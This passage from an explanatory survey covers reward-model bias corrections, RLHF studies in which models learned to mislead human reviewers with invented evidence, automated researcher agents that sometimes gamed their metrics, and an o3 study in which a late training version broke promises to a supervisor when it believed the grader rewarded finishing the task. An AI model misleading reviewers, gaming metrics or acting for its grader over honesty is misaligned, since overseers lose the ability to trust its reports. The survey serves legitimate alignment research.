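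| Answer | True reward | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and padded | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Short and careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the original scores, heavy optimization leads a policy to the padded answer, worth 3. Under the corrected scores, it leads a policy that never writes overconfident answers to the careful answer, worth 5, but leads a policy that sometimes writes them to the overconfident answer, worth 1. The table's numbers are the same for both policies, so no statistic computed from them can predict which result will follow.

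Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that reward-model benchmark scores cannot determine the outcome of a correction. They distinguish four main outcomes, according to whether true reward rises or falls and whether some other unwanted feature shifts. They then construct four reference policies, one for each outcome, with the same reward model, correction and test answers. Every benchmark score is identical in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer. Standard reward-model benchmarks also keep the test answers fixed while the policy changes.

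A developer can tell the outcomes apart by training one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then comparing the two policies' own outputs on true reward and all the other unwanted features. The researchers also prove this, although it follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The difficult part in practice is measuring true reward, which still requires expert labels or another independent measure.

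They recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-n or a short training run, on at least two reference policies from different model families. The developer should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They should also report how much the correction changed the overall size of the scores, since larger scores have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. This requires several extra optimization runs, and it can rule out a shift toward a feature only if the developer measures that feature.

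Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded. Twelve showed a gain in true reward for the optimized policy but left out the necessary measurements of other features. For five, true reward fell in at least one setting, and in two of those cases the fall appeared when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods.

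One of those retests shows that a correction can pass its own check and still fail. Across all answers to all prompts in AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. In three of them, this new correlation was stronger than the original one. Selecting answers to math problems by the corrected scores lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the models.

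### Human approval and correctness

Human reviewers do not share a reward model's technical quirks, but reward models learn from human judgments and can pick up human weaknesses. A policy that exploits those weaknesses may also mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long stories. They measured how often reviewers approved a model's output before and after reinforcement learning. They checked the verdicts on programs against full sets of tests, and the verdicts on story questions against answers from readers who had no time limit.

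The story questions used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests per problem, because reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
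|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The reviewers had experience with this kind of work, earned bonuses for correct verdicts, and spent at least as much time on the trained model's outputs as on the original's, but they had only three minutes for a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program. After training, the story model made more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

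Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that the reward models for the story task never saw the stories, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could not learn to answer correctly. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

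Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The programming task had a milder form of this flaw, with roughly a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

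The new experiments covered one of the three settings and did not include human reviewers, so they do not show how often people would have approved wrong answers after the repair. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that this is much less likely when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it.

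How much the original finding matters depends on whether that condition holds. It is easy to meet for questions about a short story, because a developer can supply the text. On tasks that people can barely check, nobody can supply the missing information, so the original setup may be a fairer model of training than it first appears. Developers can give reviewers more time and expertise, as Epoch AI did when its staff graded work they knew how to do themselves, but this is expensive and covers few outputs.

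### Tests, proofs and effects in use

The result of a program test does not depend on how convincing the code looks. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer thought of but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set, though it failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their own few tests. Tests take little effort to run once they exist, but they cover only the inputs that someone chose, and a policy can learn to write code that works only on those inputs.

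A proof checker can confirm that a claim holds in every case it covers. In Lean, a widely used checker, the user writes the claim in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and the earlier steps. The checker isn't trained on data, so a policy cannot get an invalid proof accepted by using confident wording or a familiar style. Unless the software has bugs, more optimization can only produce more valid proofs.

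The remaining risk is that the formal claim is not what the principal meant. For example, any statement about all whole numbers greater than 10 and less than 5 has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero gives 0, so a careless translation can change the meaning of a claim. If a language model writes both the claim and the proof, an expert still has to read the claim. This takes much less work than reading the proof, but few of the things people want from a chat model can be expressed as a theorem.

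Effects in use are closer to what most principals care about. A company using a coding model wants to know whether the model's repairs last, and a school using a tutoring model wants to know whether students learn. To attribute such effects to the model, the developer has to assign it to tasks or users at random, and detecting small effects requires large samples. Suppose engineers later undo 10 percent of code changes, and a new model would lower this to 9 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company would need about 13,500 changes from each model.

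These effects can also take months to appear, which tempts developers to use faster signals, such as ratings and return visits. Those signals looked good for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Automated researchers

Benchmarks with known answers give results within minutes, so they are useful to AI agents that search for better training methods. This speed also lets an agent try hundreds of methods and keep the one that happens to score highest. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic described such a search in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

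The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. It serves as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is a method's accuracy, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent, a method that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75. In the experiment, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

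Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a held-out test set. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Some of the test data came from different datasets than the training data, so the score also reflected performance on unfamiliar examples.

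The models were not trained on the test set, and the agents never had its labels, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Part of the 0.97 may therefore come from selecting the highest of many scores.

New datasets provide a better test. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to math and coding tasks, adjusting the methods' settings but not their design. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on math but failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's initial judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

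The researchers also tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production system for training Claude Sonnet 4, which was the test closest to Anthropic's real purpose. This method had a PGR of 0.78 and was not the one that scored 0.97. It improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers think the base model's initial preferences were too weak a signal. They tried only one way of eliciting those preferences and think a better one might have helped.

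In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents had less access to the tests used to measure their success. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, they worked for up to 48 hours to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but did not see the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, math or following instructions.

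For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 40 percent, while the ordinary average would be 57. The best methods scored from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking.

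For each fault, the researchers hid one additional benchmark from the agents. The top method for every fault also beat the original model on this hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer a fully independent measure of the chosen methods. The final check, which played no part in the choice, was Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations of one, three or five turns. The chosen methods improved the audit results for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used. By contrast, methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize.

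This is stronger evidence than the 0.97. But language models conduct and grade the Petri audits, so the audit may share faults with benchmarks that use LLM judges. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers scored lower than the agents' best. However, the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

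In a separate experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released model after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so this result has no separate audit. In both studies, some agents gamed the metric.

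### Does the model follow its grader?

Even a test with perfect answers can mislead if the model behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward good behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader.

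The researchers started with two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained the other on matching documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what the grader and users wanted but never showed a model acting on those preferences, because the copies could have imitated that behavior. The researchers avoided putting the claims in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

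Let $f$ be the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, and let $R$ be the share of outputs in that style. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose $f$ is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the alternative is a loop. If the copy that thinks the grader favors comprehensions uses them 70 percent of the time, and the other copy uses them 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is negative if the model follows users instead, and zero if it ignores both.

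The two parties' preferences must conflict for the test to work. In early tests, the researchers gave models only one party's preferences, and the models often concluded that the others wanted the same thing. A model that switched to the grader's preferred style might then have been trying to please the user.

The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law). To test all six pairs of parties on each feature in both directions, they trained 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's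 preferences. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, even though it could not finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
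|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore broke its promise most often when it believed its developers wanted honesty. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. If the late version had passed an ordinary honesty test, the result might have depended on what it thought the test rewarded.

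To check the method, the researchers used models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less. The researchers also trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified the right party, but on three of the four evaluations its results wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader.

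The method takes substantial resources, and a gap near zero is hard to interpret because the model may not have recalled the documents while it worked. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A more capable model might also detect that someone had implanted the beliefs.

### Assessors inside the companies

Højmark and colleagues needed unreleased versions of o3, which outsiders cannot normally examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, is not enough. Serious problems can arise while a company uses a model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize that it is being evaluated.

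On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team has company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organizations. It wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

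Assessors who are financially independent of a company may still reach the same wrong conclusion as its staff if they rely on the company's own benchmarks and LLM judges. The assessors' main advantage is that they can choose what to examine, including training records and earlier versions of a model.

The public also learns only what the assessors are allowed to publish. Anthropic had more control over METR's previous reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the company could remove any passage or block publication. The reviewers disclosed these terms and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions. They based the review solely on the company's internal report, so they could assess the report's reasoning but not check its evidence.

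Under the October terms, METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can no longer block publication, though it can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.
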